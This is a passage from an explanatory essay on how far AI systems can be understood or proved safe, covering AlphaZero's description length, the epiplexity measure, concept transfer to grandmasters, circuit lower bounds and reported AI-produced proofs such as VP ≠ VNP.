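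A proof can also certify a property without helping anyone understand it. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of millions of lines of Lean code and that two organisations confirmed it within a day. Mathematicians still can't follow it. A proof that a model never reveals a password might be just as unreadable but still valuable.

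### Restricting how systems are built

In the LessWrong discussion about inscrutable AI, one participant argued that engineers who want to make something complex and secure should restrict their methods of construction from the start, because securing an arbitrary product afterwards is much harder. Programmers who write in a suitable formal language can often prove that their software is secure without much trouble, but proving even minor facts about an arbitrary program downloaded from the internet is very difficult. The participant doubted that anyone could prove the safety of 175 billion numbers produced by a poorly understood training process.

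The participant's example was the Collatz conjecture, a problem that could easily turn up inside a messy system. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, lists the conjecture as still open, along with a 2026 proof that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 fairly quickly. Keeping programs small wouldn't exclude such problems. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* mentions a Turing machine with only 25 states that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. That conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

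Restricting the kind of program works better. In some programming languages, every loop must have a limit on its repetitions set before it starts. Such a program can apply the Collatz procedure a million times, but it can't use a loop with no limit that stops only when the number reaches 1. Every program in these languages therefore halts, and nobody has to prove it case by case.

This restriction excludes some programs that always halt. For any language in which every program halts, Legg's flipping trick yields a program that also always halts but that the language can't express. Given a number *i*, it runs the language's *i*th program on *i* and changes the answer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that other functions have short programs in an ordinary language but only enormously longer ones in a language with bounded loops. So rules that make it easier to prove that a program halts can make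 a complete explanation much longer.

Language models already satisfy this restriction, since producing one token takes a limited number of operations and a cap on tokens limits the whole answer, but their safety is still hard to prove. The restrictions the participant had in mind would have to control what training can put into the weights, and nobody knows how to do that without losing capability. Another participant recalled the expert systems of the 1980s and Cyc, a long-running project to encode common-sense knowledge as explicit rules. People could read such rules, but systems built from them performed worse than learned models on nearly every benchmark.

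A third participant proposed a compromise in which people need not understand a system's model of the world as long as they can understand the part that holds its values. Developers would then need restrictive methods only for the values part, which could be far smaller. They might prove, for instance, that the system rejects every plan that it predicts will injure someone. That proof would not show that the predictions are correct, because they come from the world model, which nobody can read.

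## AlphaZero: a short program that produces a large model

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules of each game but no human games. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore before choosing a move. During training, the program plays itself, adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search selected and the results of the games, and then plays again with the updated network.

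Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's trained network has tens of millions of weights, while the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short. They ask where the information in the weights came from.

### Rules, algorithm and random seed

A program that reproduces AlphaZero's weights needs the rules of chess, the network's design, the training procedure and a random seed. It needs no training data, because AlphaZero generates its own through self-play. Training involves many random choices, including the starting weights and some of the moves, but a pseudorandom generator makes them all, so the same seed always yields the same choices. When many processors share the work, the result can also depend on which of them finishes first, so exact reproduction requires a fixed order. A network with 30 million weights at four bytes each takes up 120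 megabytes, but if the code takes up 100 kilobytes, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 100 kilobytes.

This program is a complete explanation of AlphaZero, since anyone who runs it gets the weights and can then compute AlphaZero's move in any position. It is also about a thousandth as long as the weights. But it would barely help someone who wants to know why AlphaZero moved its queen. The code contains no openings, no values for the pieces and no advice about protecting the king. To get any of that, they would have to run the training, which takes thousands of hours of processor time and produces the same weights they wanted to understand. Very little of the code is specific to chess, and the same algorithm with the rules of Go produces a Go player.

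The code helps explain why training works. Search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns from them. This explains how AlphaZero improved, but it applies equally to its good and bad moves.

Finzi and colleagues argue that algorithmic information theory doesn't capture what happened when AlphaZero was trained, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, the training program and the trained network are practically the same thing. By the theory's measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since running a program *f* on an input *x* can't produce much more information than the two already contain (K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*).

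### A table of perfect chess moves

Perfect chess can be described by an even shorter program. It would list every possible game, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. This method is called minimax, and its code would fit on a page or two. No computer could finish the calculation, because the number of possible sequences of moves grows too fast. There are 20 after White's first move, 400 after Black's reply and 8,902 after White's second move.

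Suppose someone nevertheless had the results and stored a best move for every position in a table. The table would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries, but its Kolmogorov complexity could be tiny, because the minimax program prints it. The description stays short if the program breaks ties between equally good moves by taking the alphabetically first. If the table's maker tossed a coin for each tie instead, any complete description must also include the tosses, which might take 10⁴⁰ bits. Both tables give perfect play. The extra bits contain no information about chess, so a partial explanation that omits them ("every move is one of the best available") loses nothing a chess player would care about.

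| Way to play chess | Length of description | Computation needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax program | A page or two of code | More than any computer could perform |
| AlphaZero's training program | Perhaps 100 kilobytes | Thousands of processor-hours before the first move |
| AlphaZero's trained network and search | Tens of millions of weights | Seconds per move |
| Table of perfect moves | More than 10⁴⁰ entries | One lookup per move |

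Almost anyone can understand minimax, but understanding it doesn't make its moves less surprising, because nobody can carry out the calculation that connects the rule to the move. A short program can play perfect chess, but it would take far too long to run. Legg's slow sequences are similar, as are functions that have short definitions but may have no small circuits. A measure of what AlphaZero learned therefore has to take computing time into account.

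### Structure for a learner with limited time

Sophistication measures the structure in a string and leaves out its randomness. It places no limit on running time, so the sophistication of AlphaZero's weights is at most about the length of the training program. Strings with high sophistication exist, but the running time of the best programs for them grows faster than any computable function of their sophistication.

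Simply adding a time limit doesn't help. In one standard version, the sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest program *p* that always halts and prints the string when given some data *d*, where *p* and *d* together must be nearly as short as possible. Requiring *p* to always halt excludes a general-purpose interpreter, which could otherwise serve as *p* for every string, with all the content in *d*. But once there is a time limit, an interpreter with a timer can serve as *p*, because it always halts. Finzi and colleagues show that every string then has about the same, very low sophistication.

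Their alternative, epiplexity, applies to a source of data instead of a single string. Let *X* be a random dataset and *T* a time limit. The candidates are programs P that can, within *T* steps, compute the probability of any possible dataset and also generate a random one. The best candidate is

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(*X*)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over datasets. This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit. The epiplexity of *X* is the length of the best program, S_T(*X*) = |P*|. The bits still needed to state the data are its time-bounded entropy, H_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/P*(*X*)].

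For example, suppose *X* is a million bits long. A 100-bit program that treats every dataset as equally likely needs 1,000,000 bits for the data, or 1,000,100 in total. A 50,000-bit program that finds some patterns needs 600,000 bits for the data, or 650,000 in total. A 200,000-bit program that finds a few more needs 580,000, or 780,000 in total. If these are the only candidates, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the entropy is 600,000. Now suppose a slower 3,000-bit program can find the same patterns as the 50,000-bit one. If the time limit rises enough to allow it, the epiplexity falls to 3,000 bits, so epiplexity depends on the time limit as well as the data.

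### What the theorems guarantee

Pseudorandom generators show how epiplexity differs from earlier measures. A generator's output has low Kolmogorov complexity, even if the program that prints it has to run quickly. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length), the output is almost entirely random and has almost no structure. Suppose the generator turns *k* bits into *n*, and that any efficient test accepts its output at most ε more often than it accepts coin tosses. Then, for some constant *c*,

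H > *n* − 2 − *n*ε and S ≤ *c* + *n*ε.

The proof turns any program that predicts the generator's output into a test for telling that output from coin tosses. Probabilities add up to 1, so a program can give a probability of 2^−(*n*−*t*) or more to at most 2^(*n*−*t*) strings, which is a fraction 2^−*t* of all strings of length *n*. Coin tosses therefore produce one of these strings with probability at most 2^−*t*, and the generator can produce one at most ε more often, because otherwise checking for them would be a successful test. Adding up over all values of *t* shows that no efficient program can save more than about 1 + *n*ε bits on average. Since the total description never needs to exceed *n* bits by more than a constant, very little of it can be structure. AlphaZero's starting weights come from such a generator, so they take up as many megabytes as the trained weights but have almost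 no epiplexity.

It is harder to prove that any data has *high* epiplexity. Assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sequence of data sources, one for each length *n*, has epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log *n*.

The proof uses a family of pseudorandom functions, each with its own secret key. A program that contains the key predicts the function's outputs exactly. Any program chosen without knowing the key predicts well for only a tiny fraction of keys, and there are too few short programs to cover them all. So for at least one key, which the proof doesn't identify, no program of up to about log₂ *n* bits predicts well, where *n* is the length of the data. For a terabyte of data, the guaranteed minimum would be only about 40 bits, or five characters of text. The theorem shows that epiplexity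 can grow without limit, but it gives no useful minimum size for a predictor of text or chess games.

### Simple rules that need complicated predictors

In Conway's Game of Life, any learner can predict the grid one step ahead by applying the rule. To predict many steps ahead, a learner without the time to apply the rule repeatedly needs a longer program that recognises gliders and other objects. Larger grids have room for more kinds of objects, so Finzi and colleagues expect the difference in length to keep growing with the grid. They call a system emergent if two learners with different time limits need about equally long programs to predict one step, but the learner with less time needs an increasingly longer program than the other to predict many steps as the system grows. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

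They did find experimental evidence in a simpler system, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns, which the models soon learned to predict, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30 produces patterns that look random, and the models made no progress on them, so entropy was high but epiplexity was not. With Rule 54, the models kept improving as training continued, and epiplexity was high.

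In a second experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the state after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out the state every four steps. With little computation, the direct models did better, and at first they acquired more structure as their budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Similarly, minimax would replace AlphaZero's millions of weights if computation were unlimited. The researchers expect such drops in epiplexity to be uncommon with natural data and realistic budgets, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

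### Estimating structure from training

Nobody can search through all programs that meet a realistic time limit, so Finzi and colleagues consider only trained neural networks and estimate how much information training put into them. Their simpler method needs only the loss curve, a record of how well the model predicted each new batch of data during training. For each batch, they subtract the final model's loss from the loss when the model first saw the batch. The sum of these differences is the area between the curve and its final level. If a model's loss averages 4 bits per token over a billion tokens and ends at 3, the estimate is a billion bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and low for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

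This estimate subtracts one upper limit from another, so it can be too low and isn't a rigorous upper limit on program length. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter method in which a sender transmits a trained "student" model to a receiver. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student and the same random seed, so they can generate the same numbered list of possible training batches from the student's own predictions. The sender also has a "teacher", usually a model that is learning from real data. A selection rule picks a batch from the list so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender transmits only the batch's number, and both copies of the student train on that batch. They then repeat the process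 with the updated student.

The number takes few bits when teacher and student make similar predictions, even if the batch itself contains millions of bits. On average, its length is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The numbers for all the batches, together with a short program that repeats the training, completely describe the final student. Finding the right batch on the list would usually take far too long, so the researchers calculate the length of the message without producing it. Finzi and colleagues found that estimates from loss curves are typically several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

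### Text, images and chess games

Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. They allowed 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and trained models with up to 160 million weights. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, then images. In all three, structure was only a small part of the total information. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues also found more structure in text than in images, and little in random or repetitive strings.

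For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues relied on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If the avoidable loss due to limited data falls as (*D*₀/*D*)^β, where *D* is the number of training tokens and *D*₀ and β are fitted constants, then the loss-curve estimate for a dataset of *M* tokens, with unlimited computation, is

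S = β/(1 − β) × *D*₀^β × *M*^(1−β).

The result is in natural units, each about 1.44 bits. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues list, the formula gives the following values for a trillion tokens.

| Data | Estimated structure |
| --- | --- |
| Text | 11 gigabytes |
| Images, 16 × 16 compressed tokens | 1.7 gigabytes |
| Video, 16 frames of 16 × 16 compressed tokens | 0.9 gigabytes |
| Images, 16 × 16 raw pixels | 0.4 gigabytes |

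With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train Meta's Llama 3 70B, the estimate for text is slightly lower, at about 10 gigabytes. The best model within that limit would have about 1.4 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at two bytes each. By this estimate, the information learned from the text is less than 1% of the size of the model's file.

These figures describe what one kind of network learned through one kind of training, not the minimum size of a good predictor. A shorter program might predict just as well. Finzi and colleagues mention that a simulation based on the laws of physics might in principle generate natural data from a much shorter description, though no physically possible observer could run it.

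Better methods have already reduced the estimates. Qiu and colleagues compressed language models trained with the usual balance of model size and data, about 20 tokens per weight, to roughly one bit per weight. Larger models also had shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Some of this advantage comes from the extra computation that larger models use to decode the description. The method counts everything the student learned during training, including information it later forgot, so even these descriptions may be longer than necessary. Like AlphaZero's training program, they are also unreadable, because they consist of batch numbers that have no meaning until someone repeats the training.

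How much structure a model learns also depends on how the data is arranged. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess records that gave either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. The final position is easy to work out from the moves, but inferring the moves from the position requires a better grasp of the game. Position-first records were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models first trained on position-first records solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and judged which side was ahead considerably more accurately.

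### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Estimates of how much structure a model contains don't show whether people can learn any of it. People already know some of what AlphaZero learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The match may be weaker in layers closer to a network's output. In a different chess model, with 270 million weights, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

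In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack. They represented each concept as a vector, a list of weights, one for each activation in one layer of the network. The weighted sum of the activations is the position's score for that concept. To find these vectors, they took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a vector that used as few activations as possible and scored the preferred continuation at least as high as the worse ones at every step. For things AlphaZero was avoiding, the preferred continuation had to score no higher than the worse ones.

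Most of the vectors the researchers found weren't useful, so they tested whether each one could be taught to another network. They used the vector to select example positions, then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in such positions and trained it on them. The concept counted as useful if the earlier version improved on new examples by more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also required that activations from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better than activations from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% passed both tests. This doesn't show that the other 98% were beyond human understanding, since many were already well known or applied to only one position.

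Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

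| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any whole-number changes that fit these results would give a standard error of at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. If the true standard error is close to 0.3, the average gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

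The study also had no comparison group of players who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, and that some puzzles may have been harder than others. They call the result a proof of concept. The result is reasonable evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's moves in a short time, but weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the vectors represent.

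In one of their examples of such a concept, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used it to threaten a knight. This provoked a pawn move that weakened the position of Black's king, and the bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a slow queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. A grandmaster called the idea behind it "not natural".

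Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Their best description was that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, which would fit much good chess. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. The player learned from examples, without a written explanation of the concept or any knowledge of AlphaZero's weights.

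## Circuit lower bounds: tasks that no small network can compute

The minimax program for perfect chess fits on a page or two, but nobody can run it to the end. A much quicker method might exist, so showing that perfect chess is hard would require proving that every method takes a huge number of steps. Complexity theorists often attempt such proofs for circuits. In a Boolean circuit, each gate computes one bit from two others, which can be inputs to the circuit or outputs of earlier gates. A lower bound on circuit size is a proof that every circuit computing a given function has at least a certain number of gates.

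### Counting circuits

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions need very large circuits. His argument is only that there are far more functions than small circuits. Ten bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten bits.

Each gate in a 60-gate circuit performs one of 16 operations on two bits and takes each bit from one of at most 69 places (the ten inputs and the other 59 gates). That gives at most 16 × 69 × 69 = 76,176 choices per gate, and fewer than 2⁹⁷⁴ circuits. This count includes smaller circuits, because spare gates can copy a bit. Even if every circuit computed a different function, they would cover fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten bits. Nearly all of these functions therefore need more than 60 gates.

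For *n* bits, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 2ⁿ/*n* gates for most functions, or about 10²⁸ gates when *n* = 100. This is because specifying a function takes 2ⁿ bits, while describing a gate takes only about *n* bits if we ignore the order in which the gates are listed. Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that about 2ⁿ/*n* gates are also enough for any function, so most functions need about as many gates as the hardest ones.

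Shannon's argument doesn't identify a specific hard function, but Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out finding one, because every circuit finishes. In principle, one can test every circuit of up to 60 gates on all 1,024 inputs to check whether any of them computes a given function.

A short program could go through all functions of *n* bits and print the first one, in alphabetical order, that needs the most gates. That function has a one-sentence definition but needs about 2ⁿ/*n* gates. The search would take far too long to carry out, even for *n* = 10.

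Theorists would rather have proofs about functions that people want to compute, but such proofs have been much harder to find. Until November 2026, the best lower bound on unrestricted circuits for an explicit function was about 3.1 gates per input bit, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2022. Theorists have proved much stronger bounds for restricted kinds of circuit.

### Parity and shallow circuits

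The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A circuit that combines the bits one after another can compute the parity of 100 bits with only 99 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Now suppose the circuit may have only two layers. Each gate in the first layer outputs the AND of any number of inputs, some of them negated, and a single gate outputs the OR of the results. Each AND gate must take all 100 bits as inputs. If it left one out, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output. An AND gate that takes every bit outputs 1 for only one string, and half of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2⁹⁹ AND gates, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

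With a third layer, the circuit needs far fewer gates. It can split the 100 bits into ten blocks of ten, compute the parity of each block, and then compute the parity of the ten results. With the gates arranged suitably, this takes 10,240 OR gates in the first layer, 512 AND gates in the second and one OR gate in the third.

In 1986, Johan Håstad proved that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with *d* layers needs at least 2^(*c* × *n*^(1/(*d*−1))) gates to compute the parity of *n* bits, where *c* is a positive constant that depends on *d*. For any fixed *d*, this grows faster than any power of *n*. The proof sets most of the input bits at random. An OR of small ANDs then usually becomes simple enough to rewrite as an AND of small ORs, which merges with the layer above. Repeating this removes layers until a small circuit depends on only a few of the remaining bits, while the parity still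 depends on all of them.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow read an early manuscript of the central lemma as a student. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he recalls that he spent many hours checking every step, but had no intuition to offer when his adviser asked for the idea behind the proof. He says he only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof based on Kolmogorov complexity.

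### Threshold gates and transformers

A neuron in a neural network adds up many weighted inputs, so it is more like a threshold gate than an AND or OR gate. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Two layers of threshold gates can compute the parity of 100 bits with 101 gates. The 100 gates in the first layer test whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The last gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered tests, subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. For a string with three 1s, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

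William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that threshold circuits can produce the same output as any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided the number of digits in the transformer's internal numbers grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The circuits need only a constant number of layers, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. So if circuits of this kind can't solve a problem, these transformers can't solve it in a single pass.

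Constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size probably cannot work out the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements. David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that if they could, they could also compute everything that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a number of layers proportional to log *n*. Most theorists doubt this, but no one has ruled it out, so the limit on transformers remains a conjecture.

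It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas real models have many layers and limited inputs. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing a million rearrangements to one in 20 rounds. If each round takes two layers, 40 layers are enough, and Llama-3.1-405B has 126. However, this doesn't show whether training would find such a solution.

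Writing out intermediate reasoning removes the limit. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement only has to work out one rearrangement at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if it can write a number of tokens polynomial in the input's length. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result in 2024, in which each new token records the output of one gate of a circuit. The model's weights don't change as it writes, so its description stays the same length, but the circuit it can carry out grows with every token.

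### Why general lower bounds are hard to prove

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why proofs like Håstad's hadn't led to strong bounds for unrestricted circuits. Such proofs usually pick out a property that no function with a small circuit has and show that the target function has it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof "natural" if a reasonable share of all functions have the property and a program can check for it in time polynomial in the length of the function's full table of outputs.

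A property like this would break cryptography. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, but nobody without the secret key should be able to distinguish them from random functions. A program could do so by checking for the property, which random functions often have and functions with small circuits never do. So if sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a function needs circuits larger than polynomial size. Håstad's proof avoids the problem because the circuits it covers are too weak to compute pseudorandom functions. Constant-depth threshold circuits may already be strong enough, since they can compute functions that Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed in 1997 and that are likely pseudorandom.

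The barrier doesn't apply to diagonal arguments. They construct a function to disagree with every candidate in turn, much as Legg's flipped sequence disagrees with a predictor, and that disagreement isn't an easily checked property that many functions share. Diagonal arguments have been hard to apply to circuits for other reasons, but two proofs in November 2026 combined a diagonal argument with other methods to settle a question from the 1970s.

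### The permanent has no small arithmetic circuit

To compute the permanent of a square matrix, choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply them. Do this in every possible way and add up the products. In symbols,

perm(A) = Σ_σ a₁,σ(1) × a₂,σ(2) × … × aₙ,σ(n),

where σ runs over all orderings of the columns. The determinant has the same definition except that half of the products (for matrices larger than 1 × 1) get a minus sign. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its six products are 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105. They add up to 450, which is the permanent, but with the signs they cancel and the determinant is 0.

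A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A computer can find the determinant without calculating them all by using Gaussian elimination, which takes a few thousand operations. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent. If the rows are people, the columns are jobs and a 1 means that a person can do a job, the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a different suitable job. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

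Valiant also proposed studying the question with arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply their inputs. VP is the class of polynomials of reasonable degree that these circuits can compute with polynomially many gates. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over exponentially many settings of extra 0–1 variables, and the permanent is among its hardest members. The statement VP ≠ VNP therefore means that the permanent has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size.

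Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof handles one case with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalisation. Scott Aaronson says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the two proofs look similar and that diagonalisation should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. Both proofs have been formalised in Lean. They don't cover number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

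Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) gates for some constant *c*. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every power of *n*, but slowly. If *c* were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, Anthropic's bound would overtake *n*³ only when *n* passed 134 million. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the bound would be below 6,000 gates, fewer than the matrix's 10,000 entries. The best known circuits need around 2ⁿ gates, or about 10³⁰ for that matrix.

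The result also answers Valiant's question of how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (October 2026) included a cubic lower bound for this problem, and the new bound is larger than any polynomial.

Boolean circuits might still do better because they can work with the numbers' individual digits, and Fortnow points out that the proofs don't rule this out. He illustrates the difference between Boolean and arithmetic circuits with two similar questions. Deciding whether a two-layer circuit of ANDs and ORs ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in NP, but a randomised program can quickly check whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes something other than zero.

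### Fourier transforms, matrices and repeated numbers

The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI released matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, which converts *N* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of *N* frequencies. The standard method since the 1960s has taken about *N* log *N* operations. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved the minimum is *N*(log *N*)^(1/2+*o*(1)), where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. For a million samples, log₂ *N* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, though constant factors could easily matter more than this difference in practice.

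*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the circuits that the bounds cover. Each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available, with any constants as weights. The lower bound doesn't cover circuits that also multiply two signal-dependent values or manipulate their digits. An outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof.

The upper bound also shows why it is risky to assume a method can't be improved because people have long failed to improve it. Most experts had thought multiplying two *n*-digit numbers took at least about *n* log *n* steps, until OpenAI published a slightly faster algorithm in October. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, notes that most of OpenAI's other remarkable results were "at least supposed to be true", whereas this one contradicted what most experts expected.

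OpenAI also found the minimum growth rate for matrix multiplication, which makes up much of a language model's computation. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that an arithmetic circuit needs at least (*n*^2.25)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. An algorithm from October achieves the same exponent. For *n* = 1,000, the minimum is about 2.8 million, while the method taught in schools uses a billion multiplications. This bound too applies only to arithmetic circuits.

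Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the paper on matrix multiplication also implies a lower bound for general Boolean circuits that decide whether every item in a list is different. This bound grows faster than the length of the list, whereas earlier bounds for such problems grew only in proportion to it.

OpenAI had proved a lower bound for element distinctness in Lean, but for a kind of network other than Boolean circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) proves in Lean that any Boolean circuit can be translated into such a network with little increase in size. A Boolean circuit that solves element distinctness on a list of *n* bits therefore needs at least about *n*(log *n*)^η gates, for some unspecified η greater than zero.

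This is a breakthrough in method, but the lower bound it gives is tiny. In the audited version, the guaranteed number of gates per input bit is (*w*^η − 3)/4, where *w* is roughly log₂ *n*. If η were 0.1, this would exceed one gate per bit only for lists so long that writing down their length would take hundreds of millions of binary digits. The task is also easy, since a circuit with about *n* log *n* gates can sort the list and compare neighbours.

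### P versus NP is still open

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. As of 3 December 2026, nobody had settled whether P = NP. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all groups of 300.

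Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. He argues that a proof would have to show that every possible set of neural network weights fails to solve an NP-complete problem, along with every other efficient algorithm. A commenter replied that mathematicians eventually proved which way of packing spheres is densest, even though they had to show that no possible arrangement was denser. The commenter has a point, since all lower bounds rule out infinitely many methods at once. Fortnow's better argument is that the proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't provide a technique that works against Boolean circuits.

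The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, for some δ > 0, solving a standard kind of logic puzzle with *n* variables takes at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case. Many researchers had assumed it to argue that other problems were hard. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported OpenAI's refutation in October. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after this refutation by AI systems, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. He now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

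### Stating a computation and carrying it out

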